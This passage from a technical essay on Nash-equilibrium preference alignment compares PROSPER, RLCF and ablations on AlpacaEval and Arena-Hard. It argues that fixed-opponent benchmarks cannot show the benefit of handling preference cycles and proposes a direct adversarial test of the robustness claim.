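| Method | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
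|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, whole checklist judged at once | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

On AlpacaEval, after the length correction, PROSPER leads RLCF by 20.4 points and its fixed-opponent version leads RLCF by 16.4. The fixed-opponent version always compares the policy with the reference model, so each response has a single win rate on any one checklist item, and those win rates can't form a cycle. Making the opponent adversarial adds the remaining 4.0 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 of the 6.7-point lead on Arena-Hard.

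Most of the improvement must therefore come from other changes. PROSPER uses a pairwise judge, focuses on the worst checklist item, and trains only on pairs with large estimated differences. The adversarial opponent may well help too, but its contribution is about as large as the noise in a single run. Full PROSPER also scored lower than the fixed-opponent version on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions (69.5% versus 73.8%).

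### Why one fixed opponent is a poor test

Even if cycles were common and strong, AlpacaEval would be a bad way to detect the benefit of handling them. In the earlier example, response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Suppose the benchmark's opponent always answers C.

| Policy | Benchmark score | Win rate against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 30% | 30% |
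| Always B | 70% | 30% |
| Always C | 50% | 30% |
| Nash policy, a third each | 50% | 50% |

The policy that always answers B has the highest benchmark score, but an opponent that answers A beats it 70% of the time. The Nash policy scores 20 points lower, but no opponent beats it that often.

The three one-response policies also average 50% on the benchmark. In this example, a method that settles on an arbitrary response scores as well on average as one that finds the Nash policy, though its score is less predictable. The cycle argument therefore gives no reason to expect game-based methods to score higher against GPT-4 Turbo. When they do, the more likely causes are better optimization, better labels or a better match with the judge.

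Changing the opponent can also change a ranking in practice. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models repeatedly, using each model in turn as the opponent, and only 20% of models kept the same position throughout. Small differences between similar models could cause much of that reshuffling without any cycles. With length correction, using all the pairwise results instead of only those against one opponent raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

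### Robustness as the real benefit

Defenders of the game formulation can reply that its purpose is robustness. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues call the Nash policy's guarantee "robust alignment". That guarantee doesn't include a higher AlpacaEval score, so mixed benchmark results don't refute it.

But the promise needs its own evidence. The standard measure is the duality gap, which Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, define as

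$$\max_{\pi_1} P(\pi_1 \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi_2} P(\pi \succ \pi_2).$$

Because the game is symmetric, this is twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one. It is 0 for the Nash policy and 0.4 for a policy whose best opponent beats it 70% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues' Best-of-Nash method does not change the model's weights. It samples up to 64 responses to a prompt, compares every pair with a preference model, and solves the resulting game exactly. They prove a bound on the duality gap, but their main experiments measure win rates against a reference answer from the dataset, which is another fixed-opponent test. The gains on this test were useful, with win rates rising from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarization and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback.

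The bound guarantees little for language models. It grows in proportion to a coverage term, which is one divided by the original model's probability of its least likely response. The number of samples must also exceed that term, which is so large for long responses that 64 samples are far too few. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in the worst case. The corresponding result for scalar rewards depends less steeply on coverage, and only on how well the original model covers one good policy. Allowing for general preferences therefore makes the problem harder.

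Direct comparisons between trained models come closer to testing robustness. In *Back to Blackwell*, PROSPER beat the starting model about three quarters of the time, beat RLCF about two thirds of the time, and also beat both simplified versions. The model that labelled the training data also judged these comparisons, which is appropriate for measuring success in that game. COMAL's comparisons are similar, but in both cases the opponents were policies that researchers had trained for other purposes.

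None of these experiments tests the finished language model against a new opponent trained to beat it. Researchers could freeze the game-based policy, train a second policy to beat it as often as possible, and then do the same for a policy trained with iterative DPO, using the same preference model and computing budget. Each opponent's win rate would be a lower bound on how often the frozen policy can be beaten, since a better-trained opponent might win more often. If the game-based policy lost less often, that would be direct evidence for the robustness claim.

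Developers may not always want the worst-case guarantee. Koriyama and Liang consider the Nash objective more pessimistic than reward maximization, and doubt that it is always the right one for fine-tuning. The guarantee also doesn't always protect minorities. Swamy and colleagues describe two responses, each preferred by half the population, where a small error in the reward model can make the policy choose one almost exclusively. In that case every policy ties with every other, so the game doesn't require a mixture of the two either. If the split is 51 to 49, the Nash policy always gives the majority's choice, as a reward-maximizing policy would.
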